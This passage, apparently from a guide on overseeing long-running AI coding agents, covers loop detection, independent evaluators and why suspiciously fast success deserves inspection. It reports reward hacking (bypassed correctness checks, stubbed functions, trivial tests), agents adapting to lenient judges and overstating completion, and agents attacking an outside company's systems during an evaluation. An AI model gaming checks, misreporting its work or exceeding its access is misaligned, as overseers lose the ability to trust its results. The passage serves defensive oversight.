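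The detector looks less impressive next to simpler rules. Always stopping after three rounds saved 53% of the tokens with no measurable loss. Returning the first draft saved 86% and gave the highest quality of any practical rule, 0.030 above the baseline. More rounds didn't help on these questions, many of which have short answers that the first draft could already supply, so almost any early stop looked good. A version of the detector that also asked the judging model for a score after each round used 129% more tokens than the baseline, with no gain.

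Quality would have been 0.115 higher if the loop had always returned its best draft. Small distances between drafts show that the text has stopped changing, but the version it stopped at may not be good.

*AgentLoop* (Zheng, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that tries to tell a finished agent from a stuck one. After each round, a model checks whether the draft answer covers the whole request and whether the evidence supports it. The system also compares the latest tool calls and results with the previous ones. The agent continues if evidence is missing, and writes the answer if it has the evidence but the answer is incomplete. The system can stop replanning when the answer is complete and the calls and results are stable.

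In the most favourable comparison, the system used 88.44% fewer tokens than a rival. It kept accuracy high with the smaller of two models but wasn't always the most accurate method with the larger. When the researchers removed the completeness checks and the steps tied to them, runs on one set of tasks grew from about 3.4 to 7.4 rounds, and accuracy fell from 0.938 to 0.612. They caution that this test measures the combined effect of several parts. The system compares calls and results by wording and spelling, so a paraphrase counts as a change and may give the agent another round.

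Both of these systems decide when to stop, whereas *AgentTether* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tries to get a failed agent back on course. In the paper's opening example, an agent at a bank has to deposit a $25 cheque before closing an account. It leaves out the amount, so the deposit fails, and it keeps sending the same faulty call. When asked to correct itself, it blames the account details and repeats the mistake.

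After a failed run, their system traces the failure back to an earlier decision and puts advice at the start of the next attempt. In 173 reruns, 71% of agents were still following the advice at the fifth tool call, but fewer than half were by the thirteenth. The full system therefore also monitors the new attempt for identical calls, drift from the task, unexpected actions and corrections the agent hasn't made, and adds a short message when it finds any of these. It spaces these messages out and stops most of them once the agent has made the corrections.

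The researchers tested the system on 261 simulated customer-service tasks, 123 of which failed at first. With up to three further attempts, the system repaired 85 of the failures, while retrying without advice repaired 53. The system also used about 13% fewer tokens. Advice alone repaired 74, so watching the new attempt as well repaired a net 11 more.

That gain came mainly from banking, where the live messages rescued 13 tasks and spoiled three that advice alone had repaired. The rescued tasks received an average of 11.3 messages each, compared with 29.3 for the spoiled ones. In the spoiled tasks, repeated warnings around a required action seem to have led the agent to make new plans instead of taking the action. Though based on only three cases, this result is a reason to limit how often a detector may interrupt. Most of the messages in the rescued tasks were reminders about missing steps,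 so the experiment provides little evidence about the loop detector on its own.

The most direct evidence on breaking loops comes from an even smaller sample. *RADAgent* (2026), a system for processing genetic data, responds to a repeated tool call by telling the model to summarise its work. It did this 14 times in six sessions, and ended the loop 12 times. In the other two cases, the agent continued until it reached its call limit.

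### When repeating is the right thing to do

Agents that repeat steps often fail, but not always. *Stop Going in Circles* reports repeated steps in 44 of 134 runs on a set of household tasks, and 14 of those 44 runs succeeded. On two other sets of tasks, only 10 of the 115 runs with repetition succeeded. *TIDE* (2026) finds that agents improve less over a task when they loop more, but that avoiding loops isn't enough to make them improve.

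Some tasks require repetition. An agent waiting for a long test suite has to poll it, which means checking repeatedly whether it has finished. If the answer is "still running" twenty times in a row, even the rule that compares results would count nineteen of these checks as repeats. IAL-Scan filters out polling and other harmless loops, and without this filter its false alarms rose from 6 to 41.

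Retrying after a temporary fault can also look identical to being stuck. A request to a briefly overloaded server may fail twice and succeed the third time, while a request for a file that doesn't exist will keep failing in the same way. The harness should allow a few retries with growing pauses for the overloaded server, and none for the missing file unless something might create it.

Repeated measurement is the most awkward case for the overnight run. A program's speed varies between runs, so a careful agent times the same code repeatedly. A detector that counts only calls will raise an alarm by the third timing, but one that compares results probably won't, since each timing differs slightly. The operator needs these repeats to judge whether a gain is real. If timings of unchanged code vary by 4%, the apparent gain from 1.35 to 1.4 times the original speed between rounds 40 and 60 may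 not exist.

*The Cognitive Bandwidth Bottleneck* (2025) counts an action as a meaningless repeat only if the agent has already done the same or an equivalent thing, the environment has responded negatively, and the action does nothing to advance the task. Polling doesn't count, because "still running" is not a negative response. A retry after a temporary fault does follow a negative response, so the operator also has to ask whether anything outside the agent could change the result of the next attempt.

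Repetition justifies intervention when the repeated action no longer produces new information, waiting can't be expected to change the outcome, and the score has been flat for longer than is normal at that stage of comparable runs. If a task has no gradual score, the operator can check only the first two conditions, so she should allow more repeats before acting. Legitimate waiting needs a deadline set before the run, because otherwise an agent could poll a crashed job all night without triggering an intervention.

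At round 60, the overnight operator compares the file hashes and finds that the three modules returned to the same state after rounds 46, 52 and 58. The commands between those rounds differed slightly, so the count of identical calls stayed at zero. The agent isn't waiting for anything, and new timings show no change in speed since round 40 beyond measurement noise. She has grounds to intervene, and she can use the hashes to find which edits the agent keeps making and undoing.

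## Disagreement between a fresh evaluator and the operator

At round 60 the overnight operator knows that the agent keeps undoing its own edits, but she still has to decide whether to keep its current version. She is inclined to keep it because the tests pass, the program runs about 1.4 times as fast as the original, and she has spent $55 on it. For a second opinion, she gives a model from another company her original instruction, the old program and the new one, but doesn't tell it what happened overnight. It rejects the new version because the agent has replaced a list of records with a lookup table keyed on local time, so if two records had the same time, one would overwrite the other. The operator is fairly sure that no two records ever share a time.

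### What makes an evaluator fresh

A fresh evaluator has not read the run's history and gains nothing from either verdict. It is preferably a different model or person from the one that did the work. It receives the task as the operator first wrote it, because the agent's goal can drift during a run. An evaluator given the agent's latest summary of the task would judge the work against the drifted goal.

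Self-review is much weaker than a fresh evaluation because the working agent judges its own result with its reasons for every choice still in the prompt. A separate judge that scores every draft is better, but it stops being fresh after a few drafts, even if it remembers none of them, because the agent has been adjusting its work to that judge's objections.

| Judge | Has read the run's history | Has influenced earlier drafts | Is the model that did the work |
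|---|---|---|---|
| The working agent reviewing itself | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A separate judge that scores every draft | Sometimes | Yes | Sometimes |
| The evaluator behind `/goal` | Yes | Yes | Usually not |
| A new session of the working model | No | No | Yes |
| Another model or a person, given only the task and the result | No | No | No |

Anthropic calls the `/goal` evaluator a "fresh model", but it is fresh only in that it isn't the model doing the work. By default it is Haiku, Anthropic's small, fast model, according to Anthropic's *Keep Claude working toward a goal*. It reads the whole conversation, and if it decides the condition isn't met, the harness passes its reason to the working agent as guidance for the next turn. This feedback is useful, but it also teaches the agent what the evaluator will accept. The harness has one defence against an agent that argues instead of working.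 It stops the loop and returns control to the user if the agent answers the evaluator for several turns in a row without using a tool.

A well-written condition makes up for some of the missing independence. Anthropic advises stating a measurable end state, how the agent should prove it, and what must not change on the way, such as the other test files. A user can also attach a script that runs the tests itself whenever the agent tries to finish, so the verdict no longer depends on what the agent chose to show.

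### Why a rejection is new evidence

After following a run for hours, an operator may accept work that she would have refused at the start. The agent has also had hours to learn what she or a regular judge will accept. A fresh evaluator hasn't followed the run, and the agent hasn't had a chance to learn what it will accept. If the evaluator rejects work that the operator accepts, it may have detected a problem that she no longer notices.

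This conclusion also requires the evaluator to be competent. If it rejects good work as often as bad, its rejections are worthless, even if it is independent. The evidence for the rest of the argument is uneven, and it is weakest for the parts people usually take for granted.

### Do people defend what they started?

In the classic experiment, *Knee-Deep in the Big Muddy* (Staw, 1976), 240 business students played an executive whose company was losing money. Some chose which of two product lines should get extra funding, while others learned that somebody else had chosen. They then saw five years of results and divided a further $20 million between the two lines. Students put far more into a failing line when they had chosen it themselves, an effect called escalation of commitment.

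The effect has not held up well in later tests. Białek, Węgrzyn and Meyers (2021), in *Escalation of commitment is independent of numeracy and cognitive reflection*, used the same scenario with 365 people, about 50% more than Staw, and found no escalation. Participants gave more money to whichever line was doing better, regardless of who had made the first choice. Unlike Staw, Białek and colleagues did not ask the responsible participants to write a short justification of their first choice. This may matter because researchers have long suspected that the need to justify oneself drives the effect, as Bazerman, Giuliano and Appelman (1984) note in *Escalation of Commitment in Individual and Group Decision Making*. FORRT's *Knee-deep in the big muddy*, a record of attempts to repeat the experiment, lists one other attempt, with mixed results. *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating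 Escalation of Commitment* (2025) reports partial support.

People may reinvest because they prefer the chosen course, whether or not they were responsible for choosing it. In two experiments, Schulz-Hardt, Thurow-Kröning and Frey (2009), in *Preference-based escalation*, found that people who had made the first decision liked the chosen course more, and that this preference explained all of their extra reinvestment. People who liked the course but had not made the decision reinvested about as much. A colleague who has just heard the operator explain why the new version is good may therefore be no fresher than she is, even if he has never seen the run. She should give him the task and the result without comment.

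In a field study, Staw and two co-authors examined how bank executives recognised and wrote off problem loans. McNamara (2002) reports that they concluded that replacing top managers led banks to back away from failing commitments. Troubled banks may be more likely to replace their managers, but Sarkar's *Effects of CEO Turnover in Banks* avoids this problem by studying Indian bank chiefs who left only because they had reached retirement age. Their successors set aside more money for loans that might go bad and lent less.

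A new chief executive who announces losses early may be judging the business with fresh eyes, but also has a reason to announce them while people will still blame the predecessor. A reviewer who earns credit for finding faults can have a similar incentive to reject work. A fresh evaluator should therefore have no stake in either approval or rejection.

These studies make it plausible that the operator's standard has slipped, but they don't show that it has. The argument can still hold, because the agent may have adapted to the operator even if the operator's standard hasn't changed.

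### How the agent adapts to a familiar judge

*The Verifier Loop That Couldn't Converge*, a developer's account on tianpan.co, describes a loop in which one model drafts and another judges. If the judge's score climbs from 0.62 to 0.74 to 0.81 over three rounds, the work may be getting better, or the drafting model may have adapted to the judge's preferences. If the judge favors cautious wording, the drafts become more cautious. A judge that can see the history may also be influenced by how much effort it shows.

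The developer proposes a simple way to tell these apart: give the draft that the judge accepted in round five to a new instance of the same judge with no history. If the new instance rejects it, the two models had only come to agree with each other. The article offers no measurements. It also notes that a model judge often gives different verdicts on identical work in close cases, so one rejection could be chance. An operator who tries this should run the new instance several times and count the rejections.

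VentureBeat describes a code migration that looked finished, but several pieces had never compiled, and this took days to discover. Sean Brownell of the software company Sprinklr told VentureBeat that the model doing the work is the worst judge of whether it has finished. He thinks a separate model judge suits work with a verifiable end, such as migrations or fixing broken tests, and that a person should evaluate work that calls for design judgment. This is one practitioner's opinion, but it fits the Anthropic engineer's account of agents praising their own mediocre work.

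### Does a model favour its own work?

Self-preference is a model's tendency to overrate its own output more than it overrates the output of others. If a model scores its own essays two points higher than human experts do, and other models' essays one point higher, its self-preference is one point. The other point is general leniency, which a different judge might share.

Self-preference is easier to claim than to demonstrate, because a model may also approve its own bad work out of general leniency or because no model would have noticed the fault. A new session removes the influence of the run's history but leaves all three possible causes in place. Using a different model removes only self-preference, so it is worth doing but doesn't justify trusting that model completely.

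### Two papers that the agents finished and the experts rejected

The most detailed recent case of fresh evaluators overruling an agent comes from Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*. For each of two unpublished papers, they gave an agent the central question and asked people who had written the paper to grade the result as they would a conference submission. One question was about the personas language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when a table of data no longer matches the data a model was built for. Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 of model use and rented graphics processors.

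The agents reviewed the literature, repaired broken computing environments, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers, although the researchers had to patch one bug in the harness. The original authors rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. They objected to hand-picked or artificial data and to conclusions that went far beyond the evidence. One agent tried a handful of signals from inside a model, found none that worked, and claimed that no useful signal existed.

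Each agent also had its own fairly fresh evaluator, a helper agent that could see only the finished paper and a conference review form. Over fifteen rounds of revision, it never accepted a draft. It also raised several of the faults the experts later considered most serious, including the hand-picked data, but it listed them among many minor complaints.

The agents kept the same approach but narrowed their claims and added caveats. One paper ended up with what its own final review called "a 40-line hedged block that argues with hypothetical reviewers". These edits were a form of adapting to the judge, although they never changed the verdict. Both agents' final reports also cited the most lenient of the outside review tools, which had recommended accepting early drafts. One agent declared its project complete seven hours before the deadline, shortly after another rejection.

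Someone should have been required to act on these rejections, but nobody was. The agent working on data tables went through ten rounds of review and revision, each ending in a "Weak Reject". A rule that paused the run after two rejections for the same basic fault could have brought in a person eight rounds sooner.

The helper agent's reviews were milder than the experts'. General leniency, rather than self-preference, could explain the gap, because the most lenient outside tool gave even milder reviews.

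The experts were not perfectly fresh, because they had spent months on their own answers to the same questions and knew that an AI had written the papers. Some of them are co-authors of the study, whose core team includes known sceptics of runaway AI progress. Kirgis and colleagues disclose all of this and argue that the papers were unambiguously poor. A second run on one of the questions, with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, had similar faults, and its AI reviewer kept rejecting the drafts too.

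Both papers were bad, so the study also can't show whether the AI reviewer recognises bad work or rejects everything, which matters when deciding how much to trust an evaluator.

### What a rejection is worth

To interpret a rejection, an operator needs to know how often the evaluator rejects bad results and how often it rejects good ones.

Take 100 results that the operator would accept, and suppose that 20 of them are in fact bad. The evaluator rejects 80% of the bad ones, which is 16, and 15% of the 80 good ones, which is 12. Of its 28 rejections, 16 are correct, so

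P(bad | rejected) = 16 / (16 + 12) ≈ 57%.

The rejection raises the chance that the result is bad from 20% to 57%. That is a good reason to investigate but a poor reason to discard the work, since 12 of the 28 rejected results are fine. An acceptance lowers the chance to about 6%, since 4 of the 72 accepted results are bad.

These rates are invented, so an operator has to estimate her own. The usual way is to give the evaluator a mix of old results she already knows to be good or bad, and count its mistakes of both kinds. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* recommends calibrating model judges against human experts, and doing so often for subjective work such as research.

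### Faults that both judges miss

The rates should come from results that the operator has accepted. If she and the evaluator tend to miss the same faults, the bad results she accepts are the ones the evaluator will also tend to miss.

Suppose that 10 of the 20 bad results have a fault that neither the operator nor the evaluator can see. The evaluator accepts all 10 of these and rejects 8 of the other 10 bad results, and it still rejects 12 good ones. A rejected result now has a 40% chance of being bad, instead of 57%. The shared blind spot weakens acceptance as evidence even more. The evaluator accepts 80 results, 12 of them bad, so its acceptance lowers the chance that a result is bad only from 20% to 15%. An operator who thinks that two independent judges have approved the work would put that chance at 6%.

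An operator and an evaluator share blind spots when they use the same model or rely on the same evidence. If they read the same test report, they will both approve a program that breaks something the tests don't cover. Asking the same evaluator five times evens out its random variation but doesn't remove its blind spots. Giving it different evidence, such as the program's actual output instead of the report, helps more.

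### When the evaluator is the one who is wrong

The obvious objection to a fresh evaluator is that it lacks context. For example, it may not know that the operator agreed last week to drop an old file format, and so reject the program for not supporting that format. If missing context raises its rejection rate for good results from 15% to 40%, it rejects 32 of 80 good results along with the 16 bad ones. Only 33% of the results it rejects are then bad.

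Even carefully written checks sometimes reject work wrongly. Anthropic describes an audit of Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, which found that an agent could fail because the tests expected a script in a location the task never mentioned. In another case, Claude Opus 4.5 was booking a flight and found a loophole in the airline's policy, which gave the customer a better solution but failed the test as written.

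Two competent judges can also disagree without either being biased. NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, twice sent the same papers to two separate committees. Kirgis and colleagues report that the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and that about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected in a rerun. Anthropic's standard for a good task is that two experts would independently reach the same verdict on a result. If they wouldn't, the task may be too vague, and the operator should rewrite it before blaming the agent or the evaluator.

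The objection justifies giving the evaluator more facts, but not the run's history. The operator can list the constraints and decisions that define the task, such as the dropped file format, and leave out her reasons for liking the result. She should write this list before the run and add to it as she makes decisions. If she waits until after a rejection, she can too easily remember a constraint that happens to excuse the fault.

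She should also ask for the one fault that would justify rejection by itself, and a way to reproduce it. This would have helped the agents in the research study, whose reviews buried the serious faults among trivial ones. It also makes the evaluator's mistakes easier to spot, because she can dismiss a complaint about the old file format in a minute but has no way to check a score of 4 out of 10.

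In other cases, the evaluator accepts a result that the operator distrusts. The operator then has the advantage of having seen the run. If she watched the agent delete a failing test in round 30 and the evaluator saw only a passing test suite, she shouldn't let its approval overrule her.

### Settling it with a test that neither side controls

A test settles the disagreement better than more argument, because a fluent model can defend either position. The method is to find a test whose result the operator, the agent and the evaluator cannot influence, and to write down what each outcome would mean before running it. Hidden tests, reruns and any data that existed before the agent's run can serve this purpose.

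After its paper scored 3 out of 10 in a first review, one of the research agents ran the stronger experiments the reviewer had asked for. It then compared its method with a rival under the same training budget, and the result overturned the paper's main claim. The agent had set up the comparison itself, but the equal budgets kept it from favoring its own method.

The overnight operator's dispute is easier to settle, because the old program defines the correct output. She can run both versions on last year's 365 daily files and compare the outputs byte for byte. If they all match, she will keep the new version and treat the rejection as a false alarm. If any differ, she will treat the new version as broken, unless her original instruction allows the difference.

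Until a test settles the disagreement, the agent should pause if its next rounds would build on the disputed work, or if it might do something the operator can't undo, such as sending a message or deleting data. The run can continue if the test takes a few minutes and the agent is busy with an unrelated part of the job. When no objective test exists, as with the design of a web page, the run should pause until the task's owner has decided.

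Here the agent is still editing the disputed modules. Its last twenty rounds cost $31, or about $1.55 each. If the comparison takes as long as five rounds, letting the agent continue would cost nearly $8, and there is a 57% chance that the money would be spent on a broken program. Pausing would only delay the work, so she pauses the run.

The outputs match on 364 days. They differ on the day the clocks went back in autumn, because one hour of local time happened twice and the new version overwrote the first hour's records with the second's. The test suite doesn't include such a day, and the operator had never thought of it.

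## Why unexpectedly quick success deserves inspection

Suppose the operator sets the same task in the evening, but this time the agent reports before she goes to bed that it has finished. It has used six rounds and spent about $2. Every test passes, and the program runs twelve times as fast as the original. Nothing in the run looks wasteful or repetitive, and most people would accept the result.

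### What counts as easy convergence

Easy convergence means reaching the success condition much sooner, more cheaply or by a larger margin than the reference class predicts. The operator has her twenty earlier runs to compare with:

| Measure | Twenty earlier runs | This run |
|---|---|---|
| Rounds | 40 to 90, median 60 | 6 |
| Cost | $20 to $60 | about $2 |
| Speed of program | 1.5 to 3 times the original | 12 times |

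A record for speed is not enough by itself to cause concern. If the new run is like the other twenty, each of the 21 is equally likely to be the quickest, so an ordinary run sets a record about 5% of the time. An operator who watches three measures will see a record on at least one of them in up to 14% of ordinary runs. The size of the margin therefore matters. A run of 38 rounds would also have been a record, but no reason to worry, while six rounds is less than a sixth of the previous best.

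### Six explanations for an early finish

The agent may have succeeded quickly because it is good. For example, it may have noticed in round two that the program rereads the same file for every record, and fixed that. Or the task may have been easier than the operator assumed. If a colleague had left a slow debugging mode on, turning it off could produce the whole gain, and any agent would have managed it.

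The agent may also have found an existing answer, such as a faster version of the program saved in another folder. Fu's *Early stopping and low-quality delivery in frontier coding agents* describes a case from an audit by the software company Cursor. An agent had to fix a bug from 2019 but couldn't reproduce it, because its copy of the software already contained the fix. The agent inferred that the task was probably an evaluation and looked for the existing fix instead of working one out.

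A weak or broken check can pass bad work even when the agent has made an honest attempt. The operator's test suite, for example, passed a program that lost an hour of records on the day the clocks changed. Similarly, a timing tool that stops its clock too early would make a program seem faster than it is.

The fifth possibility is a shortcut, in which the agent satisfies the check without doing the intended task. For example, it might store the outputs the tests expect and return them instead of computing them. Shortcuts often depend on a leaked answer or a weak check, so these explanations overlap. *Is It Thinking or Cheating?* (Wang, Joshi and colleagues, 2025) divides the loopholes behind reward hacking into those in the material the model can see, such as a leaked answer, and those in the scoring, such as an incomplete set of tests.

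Finally, the agent may have done only the minimum. While training and evaluating coding agents, Fu saw agents reason about which tests the evaluation would probably run, write a couple of easy ones, and declare the task finished as soon as those passed. They left edge cases untested and never met the real requirement. Fu distinguishes this from reward hacking because the agents guessed how strict the grader would be and did just enough to pass, without altering tests, storing expected values or tampering with the scoring.

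The boundary is blurry, though. In an example Fu takes from Google DeepMind, an agent that must write its own tests writes only one, which checks that an empty list returns an empty list. It then writes a program that always returns an empty list. Fu reports that forcing agents to keep going helps a lot and that larger models tend to have the problem more, but gives no figures for either claim.

The three measures help separate these explanations. An agent that stops at the bare minimum should finish quickly with a small gain, say 1.5 times the original speed. A twelvefold gain instead suggests an unusually good idea, an unusually wasteful program, a fault in the check, or a shortcut.

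### Why speed is evidence of a shortcut

The argument for suspicion has four steps:

1. An agent can satisfy the check without doing the task.
2. Doing so usually takes less work than doing the task.
3. A very early success is therefore more likely if the agent took a shortcut than if it didn't.
4. So an early success raises the probability that the agent took a shortcut.

Agents can satisfy checks this way. *Hungry hungry reward hackers and how we catch them* describes a benchmark much like the overnight task, in which a change to a program must keep it correct and achieve at least 95% of a human expert's speed-up. It warns that a change can pass every check while gaming them. *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents*, a study of thousands of runs with three leading models, treats this as a central failure of agents that optimise code in a loop. The proxy measure improves while the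 real objective does not, or gets worse.

Some experimental evidence supports the claim that shortcuts take less work. Wang and colleagues trained small language models on maths problems in which the correct answer was disguised as the problem's ID number, and the models learned to copy it. When forced to answer early in their reasoning, these models already scored well, while models trained without the leak needed nearly all of their reasoning to do so. Because the researchers planted the leak, the experiment provides little evidence about how often agents find such shortcuts in real work.

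The same experiments also show how the argument can fail. During training, the written reasoning of the cheating models changed in length in much the same way as that of the honest ones, so length could not be used to tell them apart. In another version, the scoring accepted any negative number as correct, and some models learned to work through the problem as usual and then put a minus sign in front of the answer. Because this saved no work, an operator who watches only for speed would miss it.

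A false success is also harder to catch later than most faults. A spending alarm that misses a stuck run at round 60 can still catch it at round 70. But when a false success passes its check, the run ends and the operator moves on, so no later round can reveal the fault. She may even add the run to her reference class, which would make the next twelvefold gain look normal.

### From 5% to 39%

To see how much an early success should change her mind, consider only runs that pass the check. Suppose that 5% of them took a shortcut. Suppose also that a run finishes this early and gains this much with probability 0.6 if it took a shortcut, and 0.05 if it didn't. The calculation used earlier for the evaluator's rejections, known as Bayes' rule, gives

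P(shortcut | early success) = (0.6 × 0.05) / (0.6 × 0.05 + 0.05 × 0.95) = 0.03 / 0.0775 ≈ 39%.

In other words, of 1,000 passing runs, 50 took a shortcut, and 30 of those finished this early. About 48 of the other 950 did too. The operator's run is one of these 78, and she doesn't yet know whether it took a shortcut.

This result, like the fresh evaluator's rejection, justifies inspecting the work but not discarding it. How much freedom the agent keeps during the inspection should depend on the harm the agent could do as well as on this number.

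All three inputs are invented. The figure of 0.05 is about the chance that an ordinary run would be the quickest of 21, and it's generous to the agent, because this run beat the record by so much. The starting share of shortcuts is harder to estimate, and it moves the answer a great deal:

| Passing runs that took a shortcut | Probability after an early success |
|---|---|
| 1% | 11% |
| 2% | 20% |
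| 5% | 39% |
| 10% | 57% |
| 20% | 75% |

That share depends on how hard the task is, because honest attempts at hard tasks often fail. Suppose 5 agents in 100 take a shortcut and pass, while the other 95 make an honest attempt and 19 succeed. Then 5 of the 24 passing runs, or 21%, took a shortcut. If a run passes early, the probability that it took a shortcut rises to 76%. If the task is impossible, every pass is false, no matter how long the run took.

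Speed-up tasks may also deserve a higher starting share than others. *Reproducing METR's RE-Bench reward hacking results* reports that METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found unusually high rates of reward hacking on its research engineering tests, especially by OpenAI's o3. To reproduce the finding, the writer chose the task that seemed easiest to cheat on, which was making a training script run faster. o3 is an old model now, but the task closely resembles the overnight one.

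### Twyman's law

People who work with data have a rule of thumb for this situation: "Any figure that looks interesting or different is usually wrong." Storytelling with Data's *interesting data is probably wrong* traces it to Tony Twyman, a pioneer of audience research for British television and radio.

The rule rests on the same comparison of probabilities. If a company's user count doubles overnight, the logging is probably broken, because broken logging is more common than a real doubling. School test scores are a closer parallel. Investigators who looked into unusually large jumps in scores have often found fraud, so the scores had risen without the learning they were supposed to measure.

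Whether surprising figures are "usually" wrong depends on the field. The rule works where real jumps are rare and errors are common, and less well where a much better model may arrive every few months. It may not hold for the overnight run, since the estimate above puts the probability of a shortcut below half, though a broken check would add to the chance of an error. The rule also doesn't identify the error or catch wrong figures that look ordinary. Storytelling with Data points out that the rule isn't meant to discourage curiosity.

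### A year's work in eleven days

Some very quick results seem to be sound. Bun is a toolkit for building and running JavaScript programs, and until 2026 it consisted largely of 535,496 lines of code in the Zig language. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) describes using agents to translate it into Rust. He estimates that the job would have taken three engineers about a year. With up to 64 copies of Anthropic's Claude working at once, it took eleven days and cost about $165,000 in model use at list prices. That is about 33 times quicker than his estimate, although one engineer's guess about human labour is a much weaker basis for comparison than twenty earlier runs.

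The main reason to believe the result is how it was checked. Bun's test suite existed before the translation and is written in a third language, so it could test the Rust version without being rewritten. On one Linux system it ran more than 60,000 tests containing nearly 1.4 million assertions. Sumner reports that the agents didn't skip or delete any tests, and he confirmed by hand that the tests were running. Two reviewing agents also examined each change. They saw only the change, not the reasoning behind it, and were told to assume it was wrong.

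A shortcut still appeared at an earlier stage, when the check was much weaker. Sumner had asked the agents to get every part of the new code to compile, meaning that a computer could translate it into a runnable form. The agents replaced functions that wouldn't compile with empty stand-ins, which compile and take seconds to write. Sumner read the agents' output and noticed long comments that explained away workarounds. He told the reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph to justify it, and the problem stopped within hours.

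The full test suite was much harder to pass with a shortcut. Passing over a million assertions without a working program would probably take about as much work as writing the program, provided that nobody tampers with the tests. When a shortcut takes as much work as the task, finishing early is little evidence that the agent took one. An operator with a thorough, untouched test suite can therefore be less worried by a quick success than one who only checks that the code compiles.

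The suite didn't catch everything. Sumner lists 19 known faults that the translation introduced, all since fixed. In one, the agents had left another stand-in, a temporary value of 64 where the original program used 2,048, with a note to replace it later. This cut the number of long filenames that Bun could keep track of from 8.4 million to 270,272, and some real projects reached that limit.

Sumner works for Anthropic, which owns Bun and makes the model, so outside evidence is valuable. Prisma, a software company that put the new version into production, found that it behaved better than the stable release under the conditions that matter to Prisma, but said the translated code still needs review. Willison (2026), an independent programmer, searched his own copy of Claude Code and found signs of the unreleased Bun version, which supports Sumner's claim that Anthropic already ships it to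 customers.

### A fiftyfold gain that outsiders couldn't reproduce

The best-known false speed-up dates from February 2025, when agents were much weaker. *The AI CUDA Engineer* (Lange, Prasad and colleagues, 2025) presented a system from Sakana AI that rewrites common neural-network operations as kernels, small programs for graphics processors. Across 250 tasks, the median result was 1.34 times the original speed, but the researchers claimed 50 times or more for a few operations. Their own results provided a baseline for judging those claims, which were over thirty times the median.

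Four days later, Sakana admitted that its system had found a memory exploit in the evaluation code that let it avoid the correctness check in a number of cases. *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (2025) reports in an update that outsiders had failed to verify the speed-ups.

Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench v0.1*, an update to the set of tasks that Sakana used, describes an exploit of this kind. The kernel does nothing, so it runs extremely fast, and the evaluation code reads its "output" from reused memory, which may still hold a correct answer. This is the most extreme case of the argument's second step, because the shortcut took almost no work and produced the largest gains.

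In a follow-up study, *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization*, Lange, Sun and colleagues (2025) ran a newer system on 200 of the same tasks and got an average speed-up of 3.13 times. When they left out the tasks with exploitable faults, the average fell to 1.49. Some of that drop may come from losing honest gains on those tasks. But some kernels that passed the original check had fake speed-ups of 50 to 120 times, and a few of those are enough to inflate an average.

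The false successes could also spread. Sakana had published more than 17,000 kernels as verified, and the original system used its earlier kernels as examples when writing new ones. *Improving Efficiency of GPU Kernel Optimization Agents using a Domain-Specific Language* (2026) later screened results from this archive before using them in a comparison. For each of 59 problems, its procedure reviews the fastest kernel marked correct to see whether it games the test, and moves on to the next fastest if it does. This order is sensible for any operator who has too many results to review, because it starts with the most surprising ones.

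### A perfect score in under two minutes

A quick success can also be worthless even when no cheating is involved. *When 100% Means Nothing* (Bob, 2026) describes a loop that was supposed to improve a coding agent called gptme by testing it, suggesting changes and keeping whatever helped. The loop ran five times a day, and each run finished in under two minutes with a perfect score of 1.000 and no recorded improvement.

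The test suite contained only three problems, and the agent could already solve them at the first attempt, so it had nothing left to improve and had not found a loophole. Bob replaced the problems with three harder ones, and the next run took eight minutes and recorded an improvement. A small model then passed one of the new problems and ran out of time on the other two. Bob takes this as proof that the difficulty was right, but a tight time limit could have produced the same result.

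Someone who suspected cheating in these runs would have been wrong, but would have found the real fault within minutes of looking. A perfect score is suspicious when the purpose of the run is to find room for improvement. Bob goes too far in calling any score of 100% a red flag. Bun's test suite, for example, checks that old behaviour still works, so a score below 100% would have been bad news.

### Slow shortcuts

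Some shortcuts take a lot of effort. In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's agents spent days attacking an outside company's systems during a security evaluation, apparently to learn how the evaluation scored them.

An alarm on speed would have missed this, and ordinary speed is only mildly reassuring. With the numbers used above, 40% of shortcuts and 95% of other passing runs don't finish unusually early, so a success at a normal pace lowers the probability of a shortcut from 5% to about 2%. Where a shortcut could do serious damage, the operator should still inspect a run that took the usual time.

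### When the reference class is out of date

The estimate of 39% assumes that the twenty earlier runs still show what agents can do, which may no longer be true. Anthropic has its models speed up a piece of AI training code, and the speed-up they achieve rose from about 3 times in May 2025 to about 52 times in April 2026, doubling roughly every 2.7 months if growth was steady. At that pace, a model five or six months newer than those used in the earlier runs could account for the whole difference between the operator's old record of 3 times and the new result of 12.

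This is a strong objection. If a newer model achieves such a result in 30% of its honest runs instead of 5%, an early success raises the probability of a shortcut only from 5% to about 10%. A newer model may also be better at finding shortcuts. If it takes them in 10% of passing runs, an early success raises that probability to 18%.

Anthropic's figures don't transfer directly to the overnight task. The company reported them itself, and how much faster a program can get depends on how inefficient it was at the start. A program that already runs close to the limits of its hardware can't become 52 times faster, whichever model works on it.

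The operator can update her reference class by running the new model on a few old tasks and inspecting the results carefully before she counts them as normal. She should also record the software versions and timing method for every run, because a difference in either can make an ordinary gain look remarkable or hide a remarkable one. *Improving Efficiency of GPU Kernel Optimization Agents using a Domain-Specific Language* compares its kernels with Sakana's and notes that newer versions of the underlying software can change the speed of the original programs, and that the two projects timed their kernels differently.

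### Does inspection penalise good agents?

An honest agent that finds the one bad line in six rounds will get the same inspection as one that cheated. About 48 of the 78 early successes in every 1,000 passing runs involved no shortcut, so most inspections will find no cheating. The share that find none should grow as models improve, unless the operator updates her reference class.

Inspection only requires a look at what the agent changed. The objection would be serious if inspection meant rejecting the work or holding it up for days. A typical run of 60 rounds costs about $34, so this one saved about $32 and most of a night. The operator could spend a quarter of that money on inspection and still be far better off than with an ordinary run. If the work is good, inspection also lets her rely on the twelvefold speed-up instead of wondering about it.

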